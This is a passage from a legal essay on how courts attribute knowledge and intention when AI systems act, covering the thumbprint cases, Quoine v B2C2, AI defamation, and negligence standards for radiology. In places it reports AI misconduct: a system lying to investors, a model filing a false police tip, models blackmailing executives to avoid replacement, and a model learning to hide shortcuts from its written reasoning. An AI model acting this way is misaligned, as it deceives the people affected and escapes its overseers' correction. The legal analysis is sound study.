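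Federal appeals courts disagree about whether making someone unlock a phone with a thumbprint compels testimony. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), a police officer used a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not testimony, because it took no mental effort and would have worked on an unconscious man. In *United States v. Brown* (2025), FBI agents had made Peter Schwartz, a defendant in the January 6 Capitol riot cases, unlock a phone with his thumbprint. The D.C. Circuit held that this was testimony, because the act showed that he controlled the phone and knew how to open it.

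The facts may explain part of the difference. The Ninth Circuit said its answer might have changed if the officer had made Payne choose which finger to use, because choosing requires knowledge. But the judges in *Payne* also asked how much thought the act required, while those in *Brown* asked what it revealed.

Neither court treated the phone's contents as part of its owner's mind. On Clark and Chalmers's theory, if the owner relied on the phone as Otto relied on his notebook, police who read it would be reading the owner's beliefs, however they had unlocked it. Under current law, a suspect who works out a plan with a chatbot instead of silently leaves a transcript that police can read with a warrant. An AI assistant with a long memory might summarise its owner's plans for investigators. The Fifth Amendment would probably not keep the summary out, whether or not it counted as a machine's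 testimony, because nobody would have forced the owner to speak.

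## Liability that depends on knowledge or intention

Investigators usually read a suspect's chats for evidence of what the suspect knew or intended. Most crimes and some civil wrongs require a particular state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. The table illustrates the main kinds with the example of a seller who says a used car has never been in a crash when it has.

| State of mind | The seller |
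|---|---|
| Intention | She wants the buyer to believe something false |
| Knowledge | She remembers the crash |
| Wilful blindness | She suspects a crash and leaves the repair file shut so that she won't find out |
| Recklessness | She realises that the car may have crashed and unreasonably takes the risk |
| Constructive knowledge | She has no idea, but a reasonable seller would have known |

Courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge, whereas constructive knowledge is really an objective standard.

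### How companies come to know things

A company has no mind, but for more than a century courts have convicted companies of crimes that require intention. The courts use an attribution rule, which treats the state of mind of someone in the company as the company's own.

Legal systems differ on whose mind counts as the company's. English courts traditionally looked only at the people who direct a company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that the manager of a single supermarket was too junior to count. In 2023, Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes, so a company can now be guilty through any senior manager acting within their authority. American federal courts go further and hold a company responsible for a crime that any employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an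 appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew.

All these rules depend on a human's state of mind. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, points out that liability depends on what the relevant person knew, not on what the AI system knew. A company that replaces an employee with an AI agent may therefore remove the only person whose knowledge or intention a court could have attributed to it.

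### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on what a trading program "knew" is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, continually offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter set Quoine's prices by checking other exchanges.

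On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which could no longer receive outside prices and stopped placing orders. The list of open orders shrank over the next six days. Two traders, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions using the few orders that remained, calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

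The best price available came from B2C2, a company that traded through software written by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders for this, so he set a fallback "deep price" of 10 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.

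Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although filled orders were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a court undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side took advantage of it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Constructive knowledge can also be enough, but only if the other side behaved unconscionably.

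No human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had warned that such a lack of knowledge could make anyone who trades by algorithm immune from the doctrine.

### The programmer's mind or a reasonable trader's

Four of the five judges avoided that result by looking at what the programmer knew. Chief Justice Menon reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. It could "only do what the programmer has programmed it to do", so a judge could work backwards from its output to the programmer's reasons. Menon asked whether Boonen, when he set the deep price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

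For Menon, it would be enough for a programmer to have foreseen the general type of mistake. Knowledge gained after writing the program also counts, up to the moment of the contract, so someone who discovers a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on its innocent design.

On the evidence, Boonen had not foreseen this. He first set the deep price at a very high number, then cut it to 50 and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine lost, and the majority also held that the two traders were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That was arguably enough by itself to defeat the first version of the defence.

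Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He thought such a trader would obviously have realised that something had gone wrong, since nothing in the market explained the price. B2C2 itself had seen this at once, and early the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not accept the consequences of every malfunction.

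Mance's criticism of the majority's test is persuasive, because a programmer who can imagine one innocent reason for an absurd price, however remote, can say that he didn't expect only mistaken traders to accept it. Boonen, for example, spoke of "unfathomable" market events that had never occurred. The majority's best reply is that the traders chose a system in which nobody would review a trade before it became final, so a judge who imagines a human taking a last look gives them a protection they hadn't agreed on. But they hadn't clearly agreed to give up the ordinary law of mistake either. Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, thinks that Quoine deserved to lose but that the judges should have looked beyond the programmer, and suggests starting with an American rule about whether the mistaken party had taken on the risk.

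### A trading agent whose choices nobody set

Suppose B2C2 had used an AI agent told to make money within set risk limits. The agent learns through trial and error that very high offers sometimes sell when orders are scarce, and starts asking for 10 bitcoin. It has learned to profit from other people's mistakes, but no programmer chose the price or thought about what would happen when orders ran out.

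The majority's question now has no useful answer, because no programmer had reasons for the deep price. A court that applied the rule literally would find no knowledge, and B2C2 would keep the money even though its agent had found exactly the strategy that Menon said a programmer must not adopt. Two parts of his judgment would give a court a little help. A developer might have foreseen that an agent told to make money would exploit mistakes in general, although it would be harder to show that the developer wanted it to. An employee would also have the necessary knowledge if they noticed the pattern in the trading records and let the agent continue, but not if they never read the records.

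The majority's rule works when a person has decided how the program should respond, whether or not the program is strictly deterministic. A program that adds a random penny to each price is not deterministic, yet its programmer understands everything important about it. A neural network can be deterministic if its operator removes any randomness from how it picks outputs, but that doesn't mean anyone chose those outputs. The trial judge saw that the rule might not work for AI, and expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

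Mance's test would apply unchanged to the agent, since it depends on the price and the state of the market, not on how the software arrived at its offer. It suits a dispute in which B2C2 can lose no more than a windfall. Criminal courts can't adopt it so easily, because a defendant could go to prison for failing to realise what a reasonable person would have realised. Mance noted that English criminal law also judges dishonesty by an objective standard, but jurors apply that standard only after deciding what the defendant actually knew or believed.

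### False statements to investors

The Law Commission describes a criminal case of this kind. A company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements when it makes false claims about the company's products, so it makes them. Nobody checks the messages before they go out, and no employee knows they are false.

Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to enter into certain agreements. Even if the company "made" the statements, the Commission thinks it may be difficult to prove that the company knew about them. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the company was aware the system might send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Commission doubts they could show this either,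 because the company might not have foreseen the particular risk or might have thought it very unlikely after careful testing.

The second doubt is weaker than the first. The same discussion paper reports that AI systems routinely produce convincing falsehoods and sometimes pursue a target in ways their developers didn't want. A company that tells a system to win over investors in late 2026 will struggle to argue that it didn't know about either problem. It would do better to argue that it acted reasonably, for example by testing the system thoroughly and regularly reading a sample of the messages. A company that did neither could be reckless even if it didn't know about any specific lie. But if its managers sincerely and foolishly believed that the system could not lie, they were careless, which is not enough for this offence.

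### Deceit and defamation in England

The investors might also sue. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published guidance on such claims, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, but the guidance does not bind courts.

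Deceit is the civil wrong of making a false statement without believing it, intending someone to rely on it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or user could be liable for a chatbot's false statement only if they intended someone to believe it and either intended the chatbot to produce the falsehood or were reckless about whether its output was true. Slaughter and May, another law firm, adds that the person would need to know enough about the "parameters" of the statement. A manager who knows that a fund has lost money but tells a chatbot to say it never has would be liable even if the chatbot wrote every word.

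The company in the Law Commission's example is a harder case because nobody there had read the false statements, so nobody believed them. On a literal reading, the company made the statements without believing them, which is an element of deceit. But its managers may have honestly believed that the system's messages would be accurate, and a court would probably treat that general belief as covering each message. The investors would have a stronger case if they could show that the managers didn't care whether the messages were true.

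English defamation law depends much less on what the defendant knew or intended. A newspaper can be liable for a damaging falsehood that its editor sincerely believed, so disputes about AI will mostly concern who published the statement. The taskforce's draft distinguished between people who create defamatory material and people who distribute it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version treats anyone who "participated in, or authorised" the publication as a publisher. Someone who reviewed the output before publication, or a business that deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public, is more likely to count as one.

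An editor who checks a chatbot's output and misses a libel may be easier to sue than one who never looked, which gives editors a reason not to check. This incentive is limited because deliberately using a chatbot can also create liability, so a news site that publishes AI articles automatically can't escape liability by leaving them unread.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

American defamation law requires fault, which Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* describes as a matter of the defendant's mental state. Public figures must prove "actual malice", which, despite its name, means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

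Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds (Tedone 2026, *AI one year on*). It found that a reader in the journalist's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, that Walters had not shown fault under either the negligence or the actual malice standard, and that he had not shown any recoverable damages.

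The finding on actual malice is hard to avoid if only human minds count. ChatGPT wrote the accusation during a conversation with the journalist, so no one at OpenAI could have known it was false or doubted its truth. Employees did know that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, but if that were enough, OpenAI would be at fault for every false statement ChatGPT made about a public figure, including ones it had taken great care to prevent. But if OpenAI learns from a complaint that ChatGPT is making a particular false accusation and does nothing, its employees have the required knowledge the next time ChatGPT repeats it.

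Later claimants may have stronger cases on the other grounds. A Minnesota company is suing Google for more than $100 million because Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that customers then cancelled contracts, which would give the company the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. If the courts treat the company as a private figure, it will not have to prove what anyone at Google knew.

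### The Online Safety Act's presumed controller

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 specifies whose state of mind matters when a bot produces content. The Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, much of which is illegal only if the person who posted it had a certain intention. Under section 192, a platform has to decide whether it can reasonably infer every element of the offence, including the mental one. If a bot produced the content, the platform considers the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the platform knows who that is.

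When a bot account posts a death threat, a moderator can infer that whoever runs the account wants to frighten someone, without deciding whether software can want that. This is an attribution rule combined with a presumption about the controller's intention, since the moderator may not know who the controller is. The presumption is less convincing when an AI agent decides by itself to threaten someone, because its controller may not have wanted it to. A mistake about intention matters less here than it would in a criminal trial, because it results in the removal of a post rather than imprisonment.

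### Who knew that the police tip was false?

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken two months, which suggests that nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

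One simple offence is giving the police information about a crime while knowing that the information is false. The table sets out whose knowledge could make someone guilty, using hypothetical employees.

| Whose knowledge? | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| The model's, if it has any | No. The model is not a person who can commit the offence, and no attribution rule passes a machine's knowledge to a company |
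| An employee who gave the model its task | Only if the employee knew that the model would send information to the police and that the information would be false |
| The developers who trained the model | Almost certainly not, because they knew at most that models sometimes make things up |
| An employee who found the tip in the records in September | No, because the offence was already over |
| Anthropic's | Only if someone whose mind counts as the company's had the knowledge at the time |

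The second row contains two requirements, and an employee could easily meet one without the other. A tester might tell the model to practise filling in web forms with invented details. He knows the details are false, but if he thinks the forms are harmless copies, he doesn't know that anything will reach the police. If he knows that one of the forms belongs to the police and tells the model to go ahead, he is guilty in the same way as someone who sends a lie by post, even if the model chose the words.

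Adding employees' knowledge together, as the court allowed in *Bank of New England*, doesn't supply the missing knowledge either. One employee may know that the model invents details and another that it has access to real websites. Together they know that the model might send somebody a false report, but not that it has sent one. Knowing of that risk could support a charge of recklessness.

The fourth row shows how this offence differs from Mance's approach to mistake. Mance gave weight to what Boonen realised the morning after the trades, because B2C2 could still give the bitcoin back. In a criminal case, the guilty mind and the guilty act must coincide. An employee who discovered the tip in September and hid it might commit some other offence, but could not become guilty of sending it.

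If a human tester had sent the same tip knowing it was false, as part of the job and partly to benefit the company, American federal courts could have attributed that knowledge to the company. When a model sends the tip, the police receive the same false information, but the company has no guilty knowledge. One way to close that gap is to say that the model knew the tip was false, but then the model must be capable of knowing or intending something.

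### Can an AI system intend anything?

The case for AI intentions is functionalist. On this view, you intend a result if you are in a state that leads you to choose actions because they bring it about, try another way when the first fails, and change course when you learn something relevant. AI agents often behave like this. The Law Commission describes an experiment in which a developer gave 16 models access to email and confidential information at a fictional company, then told them that the company would replace them or that its aims had changed. Some models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even after instructions not to, and some behaved worse when told that the situation was real. It is hard to describe the blackmail without saying what the models were trying to achieve.

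Researchers sometimes avoid the question by redefining the mental words. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, counts a system as deceptive if it regularly creates false beliefs in users because it is optimising for something other than truth. The definition expressly leaves open whether the system has beliefs or desires. The Law Commission's imaginary system, which lied to investors because lies worked, fits this definition. But the definition describes a pattern, while a court in a deceit case has to decide whether a particular statement to a particular investor was deceitful. A system with a deceptive pattern can still say something false by mistake.

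Opponents say that AI systems lack intentions, however purposeful their behaviour looks. The computer scientist Jim Hendler, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You*, reasons that lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and that an AI system can't lie because it "has no intentions". His conclusion follows if AI systems have no intentions, but functionalists dispute that. An essay published by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) also assumes that AI programs lack intentions, and calls them "risky agents" whose makers should have to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm.

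Block's point about mimicry is a better reason for doubt, since a model trained on stories about blackmailers could continue one without wanting anything. Another is that a model's aims can be very unstable. A person who intends to defraud investors will usually still intend it if someone rephrases a question, whereas a model may pursue opposite goals under two slightly different prompts. It is then unclear whether the goal belongs to the model, to a character the prompt suggested or to the user who wrote the prompt. The instability objection weakens as agents come to pursue one goal consistently for days, though such consistency will not persuade an anti-functionalist who thinks intention requires conscious awareness.

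Courts may not need to resolve the dispute for every purpose. Criminal conviction expresses blame, and it makes little sense to blame something that may have no awareness of what it did. But a rule that made a company answer for its agent's "knowledge" would not blame the agent. Under such a rule, it might be enough that the agent had information showing a statement was false and made it anyway because it served a goal. That would be a function test, although someone would still have to prove what the agent did with the information.

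### Proving what a model was doing

Judges cannot see a person's intentions either, but they have plenty of evidence from which to infer them. In *Quoine*, Boonen testified about why he had chosen the deep price, Quoine's lawyers challenged him, and the judge compared his account with the history of the price. His surprised email supported his account, because a man who had set a trap would have been less likely to report a breakdown when the trap worked.

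The nearest equivalent for a model is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the Philadelphia model had written that it knew nothing about the murders and would invent a witness, a prosecutor would consider the case simple. But models also leave things out of their written reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The penalty taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts more than to stop taking them. It openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

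A reasoning record that shows no bad purpose is therefore weak evidence that the model had none, particularly if its developer trained it on how its reasoning looked. An incriminating record is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. *AI Deception* reports that models often give reasons for their outputs that are not the real ones. A model could also write a villain's thoughts for the same reason that it writes a villain's dialogue.

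Experiments are more promising, as with the model's estimate of the car's speed. Investigators can run a model again with one fact changed, whereas they can't return Boonen to 2016 to see what price he would choose if orders never ran out. They could give the Philadelphia model the same task with a form marked as a test, a real police form, and a real form with a warning that detectives read every tip. If it invents details only on the form marked as a test, it was probably treating the original form as a test too. If it invents them on all three, the excuse that it thought the original form was a test fails.

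Even a perfect experiment shows only how the model tends to behave, and under present law a prosecutor still has to prove what a person knew. The best evidence of that knowledge is test results, warnings from staff and complaints from customers. A company that tests its agents carefully will have more of these documents than a careless competitor, so it will find it harder to deny knowing about the risk.

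## Liability that does not depend on a state of mind

People injured by an AI system can often claim damages without proving what anyone knew or intended. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant had built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had used his best judgment and should not suffer for his lack of intelligence. The court still held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence". One practical reason for the rule, according to *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018), is that courts can hardly measure each defendant's abilities.

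A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a foreseeable loss. If an AI system was involved, the defendant is a person or company that built, supplied or used it. The court applies an objective standard to that defendant, so it does not need to consider what the machine thought.

### Negligence claims in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this approach in its July 2026 statement. According to Wiggin's *Liability for AI Harms*, it concluded that nothing in principle stops courts from using negligence law when AI fails. The taskforce's main argument is that negligence law has adapted to new technology many times. It defines AI as autonomous technology and expects the resulting unpredictability and opacity to cause problems mainly with evidence and causation.

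According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks radiologists owe patients the same duty whether or not they use AI. The developer of a scan-reading program may also owe patients a duty if it should have known that harmful errors were likely and that radiologists would struggle to spot them. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

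Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. The patient then bears the loss, although nobody was careless. But developers can't use this argument for every surprise, because they know that their systems can behave unexpectedly and a reasonable developer tests for this.

A developer might also argue that the AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation. The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose deliberate acts usually don't break the chain. A man who leaves matches with a five-year-old can't escape liability by arguing that the child chose to light one. The comparison looks weaker as AI systems become more capable than most adults, whose free choices often do break the chain. But the victim can usually sue that adult instead. Nobody can sue an AI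 system, so its capability alone is a poor reason to release the people behind it from liability.

Claimants may still struggle to prove what happened. Courts can read the evidence in a claimant's favor if the defendant should have kept records and didn't. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers responded to the taskforce's draft in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It doubted that this approach was certain enough, because lawyers may refuse cases whose outcome depends on it.

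### An employer without a careless employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong. If a hospital's radiologist carelessly misreads a scan, the hospital must pay even if it hired and trained her well. The employer's liability is strict, but it still requires the employee to have done wrong. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the taskforce concludes nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. When an employee uses such a system, the employer is vicariously liable only if the employee was at fault in using it.

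Hospitals have little to gain from this gap, because they owe patients a duty they cannot delegate. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that an NHS trust could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. Employers owe workers a similar duty to provide a safe system of work.

Most businesses owe no such duty to the general public. Suppose a warehouse replaces a forklift driver with an AI system, and the forklift hits a visitor. The warehouse would have been liable for a driver's carelessness. With the AI system, the visitor must show that the warehouse itself was careless, or bring a claim against the manufacturer.

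### Software as a product

Product liability is strict, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that the Act might cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but not a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

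The European Union has removed this distinction in its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which expressly treats software as a product, apart from free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It covers only human beings who have suffered injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data, so it does not help libel victims or deceived investors.

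A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, how the product might behave as it keeps learning. The test is hard to apply to a program that has made a single mistake. If a developer truthfully says that its program finds 95 of every 100 tumours, one missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. The claimant would have a better case if the tumour was obvious, or if the program did much worse on patients like her.

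The directive also makes defects easier to prove. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers gives the example of a fridge that catches fire after a software update, when the owner has no access to the code. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product didn't meet a relevant safety requirement or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

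Manufacturers also have a defence, again judged objectively, if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may limit this defence.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose extending objective standards to areas where the law now depends on states of mind. They describe AI programs as agents that create risks on behalf of the people who use them. They would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's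 duty.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument rests on why the law considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone who made threats online had some awareness that the messages were threatening. Justice Kagan explained that without this requirement, speakers who fear legal trouble may censor their own lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. In a defamation case like Walters's, they would compare ChatGPT to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, and ask whether its developer chose training material carefully, tested the model and installed filters.

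However, liability can deter the developer even if it can't deter the program. A company that must pay for careless falsehoods about politicians might stop its model from discussing politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interests don't justify a subjective standard, especially for programs without subjective intentions. That doesn't quite answer the objection, because the actual-malice rule also protects companies, such as newspapers, so that they will keep publishing.

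The presumption of intention is also too broad. The rule Ayres and Balkin cite treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow. A false answer may be foreseeable because a model gives one in every thousand replies, but it isn't substantially certain in any particular reply. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a narrower alternative, a set of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted in their goals.

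Ayres and Balkin also assume that somebody is responsible for the program. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), warns that sometimes no identifiable human is. In those cases the victim has nobody to sue, even though an objective standard makes fault easier to prove.

### The reasonable computer

Ryan Abbott, who represented Thaler in the DABUS litigation, would look at the machine's conduct instead of its developer's. He argues that American law discourages safer machines, because a careful driver who hits someone pays nothing while the manufacturer of a self-driving car may be strictly liable for a similar accident. If a manufacturer proved that its driving software was safer on average than a reasonable person, Abbott would hold the manufacturer liable for damages only when the software drove worse than a reasonable person would have.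 This function test covers tasks that a person could have done, such as steering, so the engine would remain under ordinary product liability.

Abbott's second, more radical step would be to judge people by what a machine would have done, once machines are safer than people and practical to use. He imagines a child running into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. A driver who takes a second and a half to react covers 88 feet before braking and needs about 76 more to stop on a dry road, so she hits the child. Abbott supposes that an automated car would stop in about 100 feet. Under his standard, the driver would be liable even if she had been as careful as any human could be.

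Abbott accepts that this may seem unfair to her, but thinks leaving the child without compensation would be more unfair. The law already holds slow-witted and clumsy people to a standard they can't meet. He would make exceptions where a suitable machine was unavailable or too expensive, or where there was an overriding reason to use a human.

Under his first step, victims would lose strict liability in exactly those accidents that a reasonable person could not have avoided either. Existing law is also not always as strict as he suggests. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test. In England, people harmed by pure software generally have no strict liability claim to lose. *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2024) does present an economic model that supports a tailored negligence standard while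 a safer technology is still spreading.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan without AI and reports it clear. Nine months later, doctors find a tumour that was visible on the scan. Careful radiologists find 70 of every 100 tumours like this one, and the best available AI system finds 95.

English law judges a radiologist who missed a tumour by a human-reader standard, which comes from *Bolam* (1957). She was not negligent if a responsible body of radiologists would have accepted her way of reading the scan. Under *Bolitho* (1997), their opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Careful readers miss 30 such tumours in 100, so the miss alone is weak evidence of negligence. Under a best-system standard, an expert runs the old scan through the system, and if it flags the tumour, the radiologist fell short of the standard.

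| What happened | Human-reader standard | Best-system standard |
|---|---|---|
| She worked alone and missed a faint tumour that the system flags | Probably not negligent, unless she should have used the system | Negligent |
| The system flagged the tumour and she overruled it | Depends on her reasons | Negligent |
| She and the system both missed a faint tumour | Probably not negligent | Not negligent |
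| She and the system both missed a tumour that any careful reader would see | Negligent | Not negligent, if applied literally |

The last row shows that the best system can't be the only standard. If a machine missed something obvious because of an unusual weakness, nobody would excuse a radiologist for missing it too.

The best-system standard can also mislead a court that considers only the missed tumour. Suppose ten patients in a thousand have tumours, and the system wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients while radiologists wrongly flag 3%. The system finds two or three more tumours but sends about 69 more healthy people for further tests. It may still be worth using, but a court that hears only from the patient with the missed tumour won't take those extra tests into account.

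Under either standard, the patient must also prove that the mistake harmed her. If she had a 60% chance of a cure at the time of the scan and has none now, she can show that prompt treatment would probably have cured her. If the chance was 40%, English law normally gives her nothing for the lost chance, as the House of Lords held in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005).

The taskforce keeps the human standard but applies it to the choice of tools. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use an extremely effective system available at a reasonable cost. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce regards AI here as no different in principle from any other tool. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers called the draft's radiologist example too simple, arguing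 that a new tool becomes the required standard only after large studies and clinical guidelines support it.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects more fundamentally that better statistics alone cannot settle what is reasonable. Berz would require doctors to use or follow AI only if their institution had endorsed it and they had enough information to judge its answers. The first condition is sensible because one radiologist can't validate a system, and good overall figures may hide poor results for minority groups. The second is harder to defend when trials show that doctors who overrule the system usually make things worse.

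Capable AI may change what reasonable supervision means. The taskforce thinks that professionals who don't supervise a system's outputs are likely to be negligent. But if the system is much better than its supervisor, using it is more like referring a patient to a specialist than overseeing a junior doctor, a comparison drawn in Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence*. Reasonable care would then mostly mean choosing a well-tested system, giving it the right scan and noticing when a case falls outside what it was tested on.

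Jurors may move towards the best-system standard before judges do. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes research in which people tended to see a radiologist as more liable if AI had detected the problem she missed. A hospital that buys a good system therefore creates evidence against any doctor who disagrees with it.

### Accidents, deceit and punishment

Objective standards work well for compensation, because a patient needs the same treatment whatever the radiologist was thinking. They work less well where the law distinguishes a mistake from a lie. English law lets a company use a contract to limit its liability for many careless statements, but not for its own fraud. A fraudster must also pay for unforeseeable losses, and can't reduce the damages by arguing that the victim should have been more careful. If courts treated every false statement by an AI system as a failure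 of reasonable care, a company that wanted to deceive investors could benefit from rules meant for honest mistakes. Investors should therefore be able to sue for negligence without losing the right to prove deceit.

Punishment needs more than a bad outcome and a low standard of care. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge whose defence of objective standards Abbott adopts, also wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Ayres and Balkin explain subjective standards mainly as a protection for liberty, but those standards also keep punishment in proportion to blame. An engineer who tested a sales agent badly has not done the same wrong as one who trained it to cheat pensioners. The law punishes some careless acts, such as dangerous driving, but it should label and sentence them as carelessness. An objective standard justifies fines and compulsory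 repairs more easily than a conviction for fraud.

Judging a system only by its error rate can also hide what needs repair. Suppose two sales agents each send 10,000 messages, of which 100 are false. The first agent's false messages are scattered at random. The second agent's false messages all go to customers who were about to refuse and had not asked for documents. Both have a 1% error rate, but the second has learned when lying wins sales, so better fact-checking may only teach it to lie where nobody checks. Investigators can test for this by running the second agent again with no reward for sales.

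## Official decisions: whether deciding requires a mental process

In public law, which governs what officials may do, a court sometimes has to consider what an official was thinking to determine whether the government has decided anything. This differs from negligence law, under which a court can award a patient damages without examining her radiologist's thoughts.

The answer matters because a decision can bind the authority that made it, and because people can challenge it in court. An official who has validly waived a charge usually can't demand the money a year later. Someone who receives an unjustified bill needs a decision that a court can set aside, and the court may refuse to review a provisional view.

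### A letter that its sender had not read

The leading Australian case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), decided by the Federal Court of Australia. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) told him that he owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest, and an ATO officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. Celantano noted that he had asked Pintarich to pay the tax of $821,762.75 in full while the ATO considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to show his bank.

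Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter and sent it without his reading it. The letter said that the ATO would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The bank lent Pintarich money in reliance on the letter, and he paid on time. The ATO then refused to waive most of the interest and demanded about $345,000 more.

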